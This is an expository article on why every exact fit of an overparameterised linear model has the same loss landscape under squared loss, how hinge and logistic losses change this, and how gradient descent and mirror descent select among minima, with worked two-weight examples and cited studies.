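# Why the training loss of a linear model cannot tell good global minima from bad ones, and what non-convexity changes

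## Background on fitting data with more parameters than examples

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a computer adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's predictions match a set of known answers. The known answers are the training data: pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where x might be a photograph and y the label "dog". The model is a function f(x; θ), and θ stands for its adjustable numbers, the parameters or weights. A loss function ℓ measures how far one prediction lies from the right answer; the squared loss, for instance, is (f(x; θ) − y)². Training means looking for weights that make the average loss over the training examples small. This average,

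R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ),

is the empirical risk, or training loss.

A model's usefulness depends on its error on examples it was not trained on. Researchers estimate this error on a held-out test set and call it the test error. A model with low test error generalises. The training loss R(θ) does not include the test examples, so a low training loss is at best indirect evidence of generalisation.

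Traditionally, models were kept small so that training loss would be a reliable guide to test loss. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021), a survey of the mathematics of exact fitting, explains the reasoning. The upper bound on the gap between training and test loss grows with the capacity of the model family (roughly, the variety of data it can fit), so one should stop enlarging the model at a sweet spot well short of an exact fit. Modern neural networks often break this rule. They are overparameterised, meaning that they have more parameters than training examples and that many settings of the weights fit the data exactly. Under the squared loss, an exact fit has zero loss, the lowest possible value, so every such setting is a global minimum of the training loss R.

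A curve through a few points shows how different these minima can be. Take five points with different x-coordinates. Exactly one polynomial of degree four or less, p(x), passes through all of them. If degree five is allowed, there are six coefficients for five points, and the curve

p(x) + c(x − x₁)(x − x₂)(x − x₃)(x − x₄)(x − x₅)

also passes through every point, whatever the number c, because the added product is zero at each xᵢ. With c = 0 the curve may be gentle. With c = 1,000 it swings wildly between the points. The training loss is zero either way. If the points came from a gentle curve, the first fit is a good minimum and the second a bad one: equal training loss, very different test error.

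Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, drew five noisy points from the cubic y = x³ − 3x² − x + 1 and trained neural networks of several depths on them. Even a 12-layer network with about 18,000 parameters produced a simple curve. They then constructed a network whose curve fitted the same points but swung wildly elsewhere, which showed that the simple curve was not the only one that could fit them. Adding parameters does not always make overfitting worse. In a one-dimensional illustration by Belkin, a piecewise linear model with 3 parameters gives a reasonable curve, one with 30 (slightly more than an exact fit needs) overfits badly, and one with 3,000 looks smooth again.

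### Training by gradient descent

The gradient ∇R(θ) is the vector of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. Gradient descent starts from some initial θ₀ and repeatedly takes a small step downhill:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇R(θₜ),

where η is the learning rate. At a minimum the gradient is zero and the weights stop moving. Computing the gradient over all n examples at every step is expensive, so practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates it from a small random batch Bₜ:

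θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η (1/|Bₜ|) Σ_{i∈Bₜ} ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ),

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, give 32 to 512 examples as the usual batch size.

Neither formula contains a term that favours smooth curves over erratic ones. Practitioners can add such a term, called a regulariser. A common one, weight decay, penalises large weights. Before 2016, it was reasonable to suppose that regularisers, or some hidden limit on what networks can fit, explained why networks did well on test data.

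### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, undermined both suppositions with one experiment. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained several networks on the correct labels, then trained the same architectures, with the same optimiser and settings, on a copy of the data in which they had replaced every label with a random one. The results below are for training without regularisers. Inception and Alexnet are reduced versions of image-recognition designs, and the third network is a plain one with three fully connected hidden layers.

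| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small Alexnet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 × 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

The Inception network, with about 33 parameters per training image, fitted 50,000 random labels without error, but on test images it did no better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy. Fitting the random labels took longer than fitting the true ones, but only by a small constant factor. Regularisers mattered less than expected. With the true labels, weight decay and random cropping raised test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, a useful gain but small compared with the gap between 10% and 85.75%.

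The network's size, architecture and optimiser were the same in both runs, so none of them alone can explain why one run generalised. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, a 2021 republication with an added survey of later work, concludes from this that a proposed measure of generalisation cannot be a good one if it is the same for true and random labels.

The two runs minimised different losses, because their labels differed, so they do not by themselves show that a single loss has both good and bad global minima. But a network that can fit any labels can fit a set of correctly labelled images together with a second set of wrongly labelled ones. Its training loss on the first set alone is then as low as possible, yet it misclassifies every image in the second. The ordinary loss, measured only on the correctly labelled set, therefore has bad global minima,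 and the puzzle is why ordinary training does not end at them.

In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 convolutional networks from different random starting weights on the same set of random CIFAR-10 labels. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but on test images they grew more confident and disagreed increasingly with one another as training went on. Another 20 networks trained on the true labels disagreed little on either training or test images. So one training loss can have many minima that correspond to different functions, but on real labels training still arrives at much the same function each time.

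Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that this puzzle is hardly specific to neural networks. A polynomial of order 150, with a penalty that grows with the order of each term, fits simple data with a simple curve and can still fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process, a classical statistical model, reproduces the CIFAR-10 results with partly corrupted labels. Much simpler models can therefore fit their training data exactly and still generalise well. But the polynomial prefers low orders because of an explicit penalty in its loss. The networks in the table had no such penalty, so it is still fair to ask where their preference comes from.

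The question also does not apply to every model. Wilson notes that large language models are often not overparameterised. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Such a model cannot be expected to fit its training data exactly, so the theory of exact fits does not apply to it without further argument.

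### Curvature and convexity

If all global minima lie at the same height, the obvious next thing to compare is the shape of the loss around them. The Hessian H describes that shape. It is the matrix of second derivatives of R, with the entry ∂²R/∂θⱼ∂θₖ in row j and column k. At a minimum θ* the gradient is zero, so for a small displacement δ

R(θ* + δ) ≈ R(θ*) + ½ δᵀHδ.

The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each has an eigenvalue λ. Moving a distance s from the minimum along an eigenvector raises the loss by about ½λs², so the loss rises more steeply along eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue is the sharpness of the minimum, and a minimum with low sharpness is called flat.

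A zero eigenvalue means that the loss does not rise to second order in that direction, though it may still rise further out, as s⁴ does. For the polynomial with squared loss, however, R is exactly quadratic in the coefficients, so the loss stays constant however far one moves in that direction. Changing the number c moves the six coefficients along a straight line in such a direction, and the training loss stays at zero. Wilson shows that a linear model with d weights and n < d examples has at most n non-zero eigenvalues, so at least d − n are zero, which is one in the polynomial example.

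A loss is convex if the straight segment between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A smooth loss is convex exactly when its Hessian has no negative eigenvalue anywhere. Every local minimum of a convex loss is global, and every point on the segment between two global minima is also a global minimum. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, contrast classical convex methods such as linear regression with deep networks, and describe a convex loss as having a single global minimum. This is true of linear regression when there are enough varied data. With more weights than examples, the loss is still convex, but its global minima form a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat set.

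Neural networks have non-convex losses, and multiplying two trained weights together is enough to produce one. Suppose a model predicts abx, where a and b are trained weights, and the only training example is x = 1, y = 1. The loss is (ab − 1)². It is zero at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1, but it equals 1 halfway between them, at a = b = 0.

### What "shallow" means in this debate

The word "shallow" invites a misreading here. When Wu and colleagues contrasted deep networks with "shallow models", their examples were basis functions and kernel methods. These models have the form

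f(x) = θᵀφ(x),

where φ(x) is a list of features fixed before training, and training changes only the weights θ. For the polynomial of degree five, φ(x) = (1, x, x², x³, x⁴, x⁵). A kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training inputs, using a similarity function chosen in advance. All of these are linear models in the sense that matters, linear in θ, even though the curves they draw can bend as much as the features allow. With the usual convex choices of ℓ, their training loss is convex.

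A neural network with two layers is shallow in everyday speech, and yet it belongs on the other side of the divide. Its formula is

f(x) = Σₖ aₖ σ(bₖᵀx + cₖ),

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Training adjusts bₖ and cₖ along with aₖ, so the features themselves change and the loss is non-convex. Wu and colleagues in fact used this very network for their theoretical analysis of the non-convex case. If one freezes bₖ and cₖ at random values and trains only aₖ, the model is linear in its weights again, as Belkin points out for a close relative of this network. Trained features make the difference, however few the layers.

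### Flat minima

The argument that curvature should separate good minima from bad was already old by 2016. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1994), in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, proposed an algorithm that searches for flat regions of the loss. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) set out the idea at length in *Flat Minima*, which defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weights over which the error stays roughly constant. They argued that the weights at such a minimum can be recorded with less precision. A weight that can be off by 0.05 without harm needs only one decimal place, while one that can be off by only 0.00005 needs four. A network at a flat minimum therefore has a shorter description, and by the minimum description length principle, a formal version of Occam's razor, the shorter of two descriptions that fit the data equally well should generalise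 better.

They had some evidence from a noisy two-class problem with 200 training points, where no method can get below 9.27% error. Ten ordinarily trained networks ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that floor, while ten trained with the flat-minimum search ended 0 to 0.25 points above it. Their definition requires all the weights in the region to give nearly the same outputs, as well as nearly the same error, but the algorithm checks this only at the training inputs. In the polynomial example, such a check would find no change as c grows, although the curve between the points changes enormously.

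Keskar and colleagues revived the idea to explain why networks trained with large batches tended to do worse on test data. Large batches are attractive because many processors can share the work of each step. The team trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training set, from five random starts each, until the loss stopped improving. Training accuracy was high with both batch sizes, but test accuracy was 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points lower with large batches. The full Hessian required too much computation, so they measured sharpness by the largest rise in the loss within a small box around the solution. In the larger of the two boxes they used, the large-batch solutions were about 9 to 220 times sharper. They proposed that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of the basin of attraction of a sharp minimum (the set of starting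 points from which training ends there), while large-batch gradients have too little noise to do this.

The correlation was striking, but batch size changes several things at once. With large batches, the weights receive fewer updates in each pass through the data and, as *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) noted, end up closer to where they started. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), later experiments traced the test gap to the small number of updates and removed the gap by adjusting that number. This weakens the case that sharpness causes the gap, and researchers disputed for years whether flat minima generalise better.

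In late 2016, curvature was the leading proposed way to tell good minima from bad ones. Zhang and colleagues tried it on linear models, whose Hessian can be written in one line, and found that the Hessian is the same at every global minimum.

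## The 2016–2017 argument that all global minima of a linear model look alike

The argument takes up a few lines near the end of the paper in which Zhang and colleagues reported the random-label experiment. They stack the n training inputs as the rows of a matrix X, with one column for each of the d features, and assume that no row is a linear combination of the others. If d is larger than n, the equations Xw = y have infinitely many solutions w for any labels y.

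*To Each Optimizer a Norm, To Each Norm its Generalization* (2020) studies this same regression problem and describes the exact fits that different optimisers reach as potentially "vastly different" on new data. As with networks, one can deliberately make an exact fit that does badly on new data by also fitting wrong labels on extra inputs.

### Deriving the Hessian

Take a linear model with prediction ŷᵢ = θᵀφ(xᵢ) on example i. Its training loss is

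R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(ŷᵢ, yᵢ).

The weight θⱼ affects the loss only by changing the predictions, and it changes ŷᵢ at the constant rate φⱼ(xᵢ), the j-th feature of example i. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss in θⱼ is

∂R/∂θⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ′(ŷᵢ, yᵢ) φⱼ(xᵢ),

where ℓ′ is the derivative of ℓ with respect to the prediction. Now differentiate again, this time in θₖ. The features do not depend on the weights, so only ℓ′ changes, and another factor φₖ(xᵢ) comes out:

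∂²R/∂θⱼ∂θₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ″(ŷᵢ, yᵢ) φⱼ(xᵢ) φₖ(xᵢ).

Collecting these entries for all j and k gives the Hessian,

H(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ″(ŷᵢ, yᵢ) φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ.

The weights enter this formula only through the prediction ŷᵢ. At an exact fit, ŷᵢ equals yᵢ for every example, so ℓ″(ŷᵢ, yᵢ) becomes ℓ″(yᵢ, yᵢ), which depends on the example and the choice of loss but not on θ. Everything else in the sum is a fixed feature, so the Hessian is the same at every exact fit. With the squared loss, ℓ″ is always 2, so the Hessian is the same at every point of weight space.

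Zhang and colleagues write the result as (1/n) Xᵀ diag(β) X, where βᵢ = ℓ″(yᵢ, yᵢ), and add that a similar formula holds when each label is a vector. Recht, a co-author of that paper, presented the same fact at the 2017 ICLR conference, in the slides for the talk *what can deep learning learn from linear regression?*, and then asked which solution one should pick. Wu and colleagues derived the formula again that year, in an appendix on "shallow" models.

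Zhang and colleagues cite *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2014) for the statement that all the minima have equal curvature, and they kept the citation when they republished their own paper in 2021. The citation is odd because the main text of the cited paper deals with multilayer networks, whose loss it approximates by the energy of a spin glass, a physicist's model of a disordered magnet. Its most relevant remark is that the minima of large networks tend to have many Hessian eigenvalues near zero. The derivation above does not depend on the citation.

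In the cited paper, Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with one hidden layer on shrunken images of handwritten digits, and computed the correlation between training loss and test loss for each network size. The correlation fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden units to 0.41 with 500, so training loss was a poorer guide to test loss in the larger networks.

### An example with two weights

The smallest case has two weights and one training example, x = (1, 2) with label y = 2. The features are the two inputs themselves, and the loss is

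R(θ) = (θ₁ + 2θ₂ − 2)².

The loss (θ₁ + 2θ₂ − 2)² is zero along the whole line θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 2, which includes the points (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.8). With x = (1, 2), the Hessian at every point is 2xxᵀ = [[2, 4], [4, 8]], which has eigenvalues 10 and 0. The eigenvalue 10 corresponds to the direction (1, 2), perpendicular to the line. A step of length 0.1 in that direction from any point on the line raises the loss from 0 to 0.05. The eigenvalue 0 corresponds to the direction (2, −1), along the line.

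Suppose the true weights are (2, 0), so the label is always twice the first feature, and the test features are independent with mean zero and variance 1. A solution's expected squared error on new data is then its squared distance from the true weights. For (0, 1), this is 2² + 1² = 5.

| Weights | Training loss | Hessian eigenvalues | Prediction for x = (1, 0), true answer 2 | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
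| (2, 0) | 0 | 10 and 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.8) | 0 | 10 and 0 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 10 and 0 | 0 | 5 |
| (−18, 10) | 0 | 10 and 0 | −18 | 500 |

The last row is there to show that the test error has no upper limit, as with a growing c in the polynomial example.

### Identical landscapes

Equal Hessians alone would not rule out a difference between good and bad minima of a linear model. The loss could still differ in its third derivatives, or in its shape further from the minimum. For example, s² and s² + s³ have the same second derivative at s = 0, but near that point s² + s³ rises faster for positive s than for negative s.

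They cannot, and the proof is shorter than the derivation of the Hessian. Let θ and θ′ be any two exact fits, and let v = θ′ − θ. Both predict yᵢ on example i, so vᵀφ(xᵢ) = yᵢ − yᵢ = 0 for every i. In other words, v lies in the null space, the set of directions in which the weights can move without changing any training prediction. Now displace both solutions by the same vector δ. The predictions at θ′ + δ are

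(θ′ + δ)ᵀφ(xᵢ) = (θ + δ)ᵀφ(xᵢ) + vᵀφ(xᵢ) = (θ + δ)ᵀφ(xᵢ),

exactly those at θ + δ. Since the loss depends on the weights only through the training predictions,

R(θ′ + δ) = R(θ + δ)

for every δ, large or small. The landscape around θ′ is the landscape around θ, moved over by v.

All derivatives of the loss, not only the second, are therefore the same at (2, 0) as at (−18, 10). The same is true of any other quantity computed from the loss at given displacements from a minimum, such as the distance one can move in a given direction before the loss reaches 1, the largest rise within a box of fixed size, or the average rise under random noise of fixed strength.

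The proof also covers the noise in stochastic gradient descent. Each example's loss depends on θ only through that example's prediction, so a random batch gives the same gradient at θ′ + δ as at θ + δ. If two training runs start with parameters that differ by v and use the same batches in the same order, their parameters will differ by v throughout training. All the minima of a linear model are equally sharp, so gradient noise cannot lead training to flat minima rather than sharp ones, which is the effect Keskar and colleagues proposed for networks.

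Recht's slides state that all the minima have the same curvature, but still label solutions with small norm (short weight vectors) "flat" and solutions with large norm "sharp", on the grounds that the loss at a large-norm solution fluctuates more when the parameters change a little. The proof shows that this is false for changes of a fixed size, but it is true if the change is a fixed fraction of the weight vector's length. In the example, a change of 1% of the length in the worst direction raises the loss by 0.0020 at (2, 0), by 0.0005 at (0, 1) and by 0.0004 at (0.4, 0.8). These differences come entirely from the lengths of the vectors, because the curvature is the same at all three points. The resulting order doesn't help identify the good solution either, since the perfect solution (2, 0) comes out as the sharpest of the three.

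Hu and Hodgkinson (2026), in *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators*, derive a score for comparing overparameterised linear models, each represented by the exact fit that minimises some penalty on the weights. When the penalty is the Euclidean norm, the score separates in the same way into 2 log‖θ‖, which depends on the solution, plus a sharpness term, (1/n) log det(XXᵀ) − log n, which depends only on the training inputs. In the two-weight example, XXᵀ is the single number 5, so the sharpness term is log 5 for every solution. For penalties with higher powers of the weights, the sharpness term also depends on the individual weights. By the proof above, this dependence cannot come from the training loss, so it must come from the penalty.

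### Fixed features

The proof requires that the features are fixed and that each example has a single prediction that minimises its loss. The Hessian version also requires the loss to be smooth at that prediction. The absolute error |ŷ − y| has a kink there, and therefore no Hessian, but only one prediction minimises it, so the landscapes around any two exact fits are still identical.

What goes wrong when the features are trained is visible in the general formula for the Hessian. For any model f(x; θ) that is smooth in its weights,

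H(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ ℓ″ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ + ℓ′ ∇²f(xᵢ) ],

where the derivatives of f are with respect to θ. At an exact fit under a smooth loss ℓ′ is zero and the second term disappears, for a neural network as much as for a linear model. The first term remains. In a linear model ∇f(xᵢ) is the fixed vector φ(xᵢ). In a network it changes with the weights, and so the Hessian can differ from one exact fit to the next.

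In the model abx from the previous section, with its loss (ab − 1)², curvature varies among the global minima. Wherever ab = 1, the largest Hessian eigenvalue is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 at a = b = 1 but 8.5 at a = 2, b = ½. The difference in curvature does not correspond to a difference in generalisation here, because both settings compute the same function, f(x) = x.

The set of minima also changes shape, from a straight line for the linear model to the curve ab = 1 here. The halfway point between two nearby minima on one branch lies slightly off the curve, where the loss is positive. According to *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (2020), this is typical. With m parameters and n < m equations, the exact solutions of a non-linear system generally form a curved surface of dimension m − n, and the loss is then non-convex in every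 neighbourhood of every solution.

The global minima of a linear model look alike because its predictions are linear in the weights, not because its loss is convex. Wu and colleagues titled their appendix "landscape of convex model", but the proof never uses convexity. If the squared error e² in a linear model is replaced with e²/(1 + e²), which levels off for large errors, the training loss is no longer convex, but the loss still looks the same around every exact fit. Convexity alone also doesn't make minima alike. A model that predicts (a/√b)x, with b > 0, has squared loss a²/b on the single training example x = 1, y = 0. This loss is convex and has a minimum wherever a = 0, but the curvature across this line of minima is 2/b, which is 2 at b = 1 and 0.5 at b = 4.

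The proof does not require an exact fit. Suppose the example (1, 2) occurs twice in the data, once with label 1 and once with label 3. No weights fit both, but the weights that minimize the squared loss are those that predict 2, which form the same line as before. More generally, if ℓ is strictly convex in the prediction, all global minima must make the same training predictions, since otherwise the point halfway between two that disagree would have a lower loss. The minima therefore differ only by null-space directions, and the proof still holds.

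### Hinge loss

Wu and colleagues state that for most losses used in practice ℓ″ is a constant at ŷ = y, and they give two examples, the squared loss and the hinge loss. The second is a mistake. The hinge loss is for classification with labels +1 and −1, where the sign of the prediction decides the class, and it equals

max(0, 1 − yŷ).

The hinge loss falls in a straight line until yŷ reaches 1 and is zero from there on. Its only kink is at ŷ = y, where yŷ is exactly 1. Molitor, Needell and Ward (2019), in *Bias of Homotopic Gradient Descent for the Hinge Loss*, note that even the first derivative does not exist at this point.

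A more serious problem is that the hinge loss has no single best prediction. Any ŷ of at least 1 gives zero loss on an example with label +1. If the training example (1, 2) has this label, the minima fill the half-plane θ₁ + 2θ₂ ≥ 1 instead of a line. The Hessian is zero inside the half-plane, so the curvature is still constant in a trivial sense. But the minima no longer have identical surroundings. From (5, 0) one can move about 1.8 in any direction without raising the loss, from (3, 0) only about 0.9, and (1, 0) lies on the edge.

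So with hinge loss the training loss does distinguish between minima by their distance to the edge, but this distance is a poor sign of quality. The solutions (1, 0), (3, 0) and (5, 0) lie at different distances from the edge, yet they classify every input identically because they are positive multiples of one another. The solution (0, 2.5) is exactly as far from the edge as (5, 0), but it classifies by the second feature instead of the first. If only the first feature matters and the two are independent, (5, 0) is always right and (0, 2.5) does no better than chance.

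It is more informative to compare weight vectors of equal length or, equivalently, to look for the shortest vector in the region. Molitor and colleagues explain that the shortest zero-loss vector has the largest margin, meaning that its decision boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training point. The hinge loss alone does not lead to this vector. *Implicitly Maximizing Margins with the Hinge Loss* (Lizama, 2020) shows, with a picture of the gradient's flow, that the gradient vanishes once every example satisfies yŷ > 1. Training therefore stops soon after it enters the region, wherever that is.

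### Logistic loss

Classifiers are usually trained with the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−yŷ)), or its extension to many classes, the cross-entropy. With these losses the argument fails at an earlier step, because there may be no global minimum to examine. The loss is positive for every finite prediction and keeps falling as yŷ grows.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, give a short proof that no finite minimum exists when the data are separable, that is, when some weight vector w* puts every training example in its correct class. Multiply each input by its label, so that w*ᵀxᵢ > 0 for all i. At any weights w, the slope of the loss in the direction w* is proportional to

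Σᵢ ℓ′(wᵀxᵢ) w*ᵀxᵢ.

Every ℓ′ is negative and every w*ᵀxᵢ is positive, so the sum is negative. The loss therefore falls in the direction w* from every point, so no point is a minimum. This applies to any overparameterised model in which the rows of X are linearly independent, because Xw = y then has a solution for any labels of ±1, and that solution separates the data. The logistic loss of such a model has no minimum at any finite w.

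The logistic loss has a lower limit of zero, and *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) points out that scaling up any separating weight vector approaches it. So instead of a line of minima, there are infinitely many directions along which the loss tends to zero, and the curvature fades along each of them. For the example (1, 2) labelled +1, the largest Hessian eigenvalue is about 0.5 at the weight vector (2, 0) and about 0.0002 at (10, 0), although both weight vectors classify every input the same way.

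The logistic loss ranks these directions when the vectors have equal length, whereas the squared loss is the same at every exact fit. Take two training inputs, (1, 2) and (1, −1), both labelled +1. The vectors (10, 0) and (8, 6) both have length 10 and classify both inputs correctly. The average loss is about 0.00005 for the first and 0.06 for the second, because the second leaves the input (1, −1) closer to its decision boundary. The loss itself therefore favours large margins, and Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest margin.

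Part of the argument still holds. Any loss, including logistic and hinge, has the same shape around two weight vectors that make the same training predictions, because that half of the proof needs only fixed features. If the targets are probabilities such as 0.9 instead of hard labels, the cross-entropy again has a single best prediction, so the whole argument applies.

### Two conclusions from one fact

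The mathematics for the squared loss is not in dispute, but the two groups drew opposite lessons from it. Wu and colleagues concluded that "optimizers themselves are unable to find the solution generalizing better", and that only a suitable regulariser can lead to a simple solution. Zhang and colleagues asked what distinguishes the minima if curvature does not, and looked at the solution that SGD reaches.

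To support their view, Wu and colleagues fitted kernel ridge regression, a kernel method with a penalty on the weights, to the same five noisy points as their neural networks, using polynomial kernels of increasing order. The high-order fits swung wildly, while the networks stayed smooth. But they had set the strength of the penalty to 0.01, so the overfitting models were already regularised. The experiment therefore supports the need for a stronger or different penalty, which is a weaker claim than the one in the appendix.

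In the two-weight example, the test error depends on the choice of penalty. A slight penalty on the squared length of θ gives a solution close to (0.4, 0.8), with a test error of about 3.2. A slight penalty on |θ₁| + |θ₂|, a common way to favour solutions with few non-zero weights, gives a solution close to (0, 1), with a test error of about 5. The true weights (2, 0) also have just one non-zero entry, but |θ₁| + |θ₂| is 2 there and only 1 at (0, 1). Penalising only θ₂ would give (2, 0) exactly, but choosing that penalty would require already knowing that the second feature is irrelevant.

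No other way of using the training data would solve this problem. If the true weights were (0, 1) instead, the training example would still be (1, 2) with label 2, and the loss would be the same function of θ, but (0, 1) would now have a test error of 0 and (2, 0) a test error of 5. Any rule that chooses a solution from the training data alone must choose the same one in both cases. It can be right in one of them only because it favours a certain kind of solution in advance, and the true one happens to be of that kind. This is also true for neural networks, but the shape of a network's loss around its minima may favour some of them over others, while a linear model's squared loss favours none.

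However, a penalty is not the only thing that can favour some minima over others, so the conclusion of Wu and colleagues goes further than their premise. Because the minima all look alike, the loss does not steer an optimiser towards the better ones. But the optimiser still stops at one of them, and which one depends on where it started and how it takes its steps, neither of which is part of the landscape. Zhang and colleagues showed that, with no regulariser in the loss, SGD started from zero weights ends at the shortest exact fit, which is (0.4, 0.8) in the example.

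## How optimisers choose among a linear model's minima (2016 onwards)

The squared loss of a linear model has the same shape around every exact fit, yet gradient descent from a given starting point always ends at the same one. By the slope formula in the previous section, the gradient of this loss is a weighted sum of the training examples' feature vectors φ(xᵢ), so every step lies in their span, the set of all such sums. The null space is perpendicular to the span, so no step changes the null-space part of the weights, and it is the same at the end as at the start.

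In the two-weight example, the gradient is 2(θ₁ + 2θ₂ − 2) times (1, 2). From (0, 0), with a learning rate of 0.05, gradient descent goes to (0.2, 0.4), then (0.3, 0.6), then (0.35, 0.7). Each step halves the remaining error, and the weights converge to (0.4, 0.8). The starting point (2, −1) also predicts 0 on the training example, so gradient descent takes the same steps from there, with the same training loss at each one, but converges to (2.4, −0.2). With true weights (2, 0), the test error is 3.2 for the first run and 0.2 for the second.

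The end point θ∞ is also the exact fit nearest to the start θ₀. If θ′ is any other exact fit, then θ∞ − θ₀ lies in the span and θ′ − θ∞ in the null space. The two are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras

‖θ′ − θ₀‖² = ‖θ∞ − θ₀‖² + ‖θ′ − θ∞‖²,

which makes θ′ further from the start than θ∞ is. For a start at zero, the nearest exact fit is the shortest one, the minimum-norm solution.

Zhang and colleagues used the same fact to compute SGD's end point without running it. If the weights start at zero and stay in the span, then θ = Xᵀα, where α holds one coefficient per training example. Substituting this into Xθ = y gives XXᵀα = y, which has exactly one solution. In the example, this equation is 5α = 2, so α = 0.4 and θ = 0.4 × (1, 2). The matrix XXᵀ contains only dot products between training examples, so the method still works when there are too many features to list, as in most kernel methods.

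Little else affects the end point, as Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) point out in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*. As long as training reaches zero loss, the learning rate, the batch size and the choice among losses that have a single best prediction make no difference. With a zero start, neither does momentum (adding part of the previous step to the current one). A moderate learning rate does change the direction from which SGD approaches the end point, and *Direction Matters* (Wu, Braverman and colleagues, 2020) shows that this is important if training stops early. Random label noise can push a network along its set of minima, but not a linear model, because a gradient computed from a wrong label is still a multiple of φ(xᵢ).

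### Equal basins

The basin of attraction of a minimum θ* is θ* plus the span of the training feature vectors. In the example this is the line through θ* in the direction (1, 2). A start at (1, −2) leads to the perfect solution (2, 0), and a start at (−19, 8) leads to the very bad one (−18, 10). The basins are infinite parallel lines that together fill the plane. In larger models they are parallel flat slices with n dimensions. So a good minimum of a linear model does not have a bigger basin than a bad one, and the chance of ending near it depends only on how one draws the starting weights.

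Random starting weights are usually a bad idea in such a model. If each has mean zero and variance s², the expected test error in the example rises from 3.2 to 3.2 + s². With d weights and n examples, there are d − n null-space directions. Under the same assumptions about the test features, the increase is then (d − n)s², which more training does not reduce.

A slight penalty on the squared length of θ shrinks the null-space part of θ at every step. The regulariser that Wu, Zhu and E called for in 2017 can therefore lead from any start to practically the same solution as starting from zero without a regulariser.

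### Other update rules

If the optimiser multiplies the gradient for θ₁ by 4 and leaves the gradient for θ₂ alone, its steps go in the direction (4, 2). Starting from zero, it ends at (1, 0.5), with a test error of 1.25. This solution is longer than (0.4, 0.8), but it has the smallest value of θ₁²/4 + θ₂² of all the exact fits. Doubling the first feature and using ordinary gradient descent would produce the same predictions.

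Mirror descent is a family of methods that includes both the ordinary and the rescaled update. It applies the gradient step to a transformed copy of the weights:

∇ψ(θₜ₊₁) = ∇ψ(θₜ) − η ∇R(θₜ).

Here ψ, the potential, is a strongly convex function chosen in advance. With ψ = ½‖θ‖² this is gradient descent, and with ψ = ½(θ₁²/4 + θ₂²) it is the rescaled version. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that if mirror descent reaches zero loss, and the loss has a single best prediction for each example, it ends at the exact fit that minimises

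D(θ, θ₀) = ψ(θ) − ψ(θ₀) − ∇ψ(θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀).

This quantity, the Bregman divergence, replaces the squared distance from the start. If training begins where ψ is smallest, it ends at the exact fit with the smallest ψ. The proof is the earlier argument with ∇ψ(θ) in place of θ. Every step changes ∇ψ(θ) by a vector in the span, so ∇ψ(θ∞) − ∇ψ(θ₀) is perpendicular to the null space, and this is the condition for θ∞ to minimise D among the exact fits.

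The entropic form of mirror descent uses ψ = Σᵢ (θᵢ log θᵢ − θᵢ). Each step multiplies θᵢ by exp(−η ∂R/∂θᵢ), so weights stay positive and change by a percentage instead of a fixed amount. If they all start near zero, a few grow large while the rest stay small, and the end point approximately minimises the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights. In the example, a start at (0.01, 0.01) leads to about (0.10, 0.95), and a start at (0.0001, 0.0001) leads to about (0.01, 0.995). The smallest possible ℓ1 norm is 1, at (0, 1).

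How small must the start be? Malitsky and Posch (2025), in *Entropic Mirror Descent for Linear Systems*, review two kinds of answer for systems with nonnegative weights. If all d weights start at s and the smallest possible ℓ1 norm is m, the excess over m is at most

m log d / (log(1/s) + log(m/d)),

provided the starting weights sum to less than m. This bound shrinks very slowly as s falls. In the example it is 0.18 for s = 0.01 and 0.08 for s = 0.0001, whereas the actual excess is 0.05 and 0.005. Malitsky and Posch show that the bound is nearly the best possible if it has to hold for every problem, but the worst problem is a different one for each s. For one fixed problem, under mild conditions, the excess falls like a power of s, as it does here. They also show that no fixed learning rate works for all labels, and they propose one that adapts at each step.

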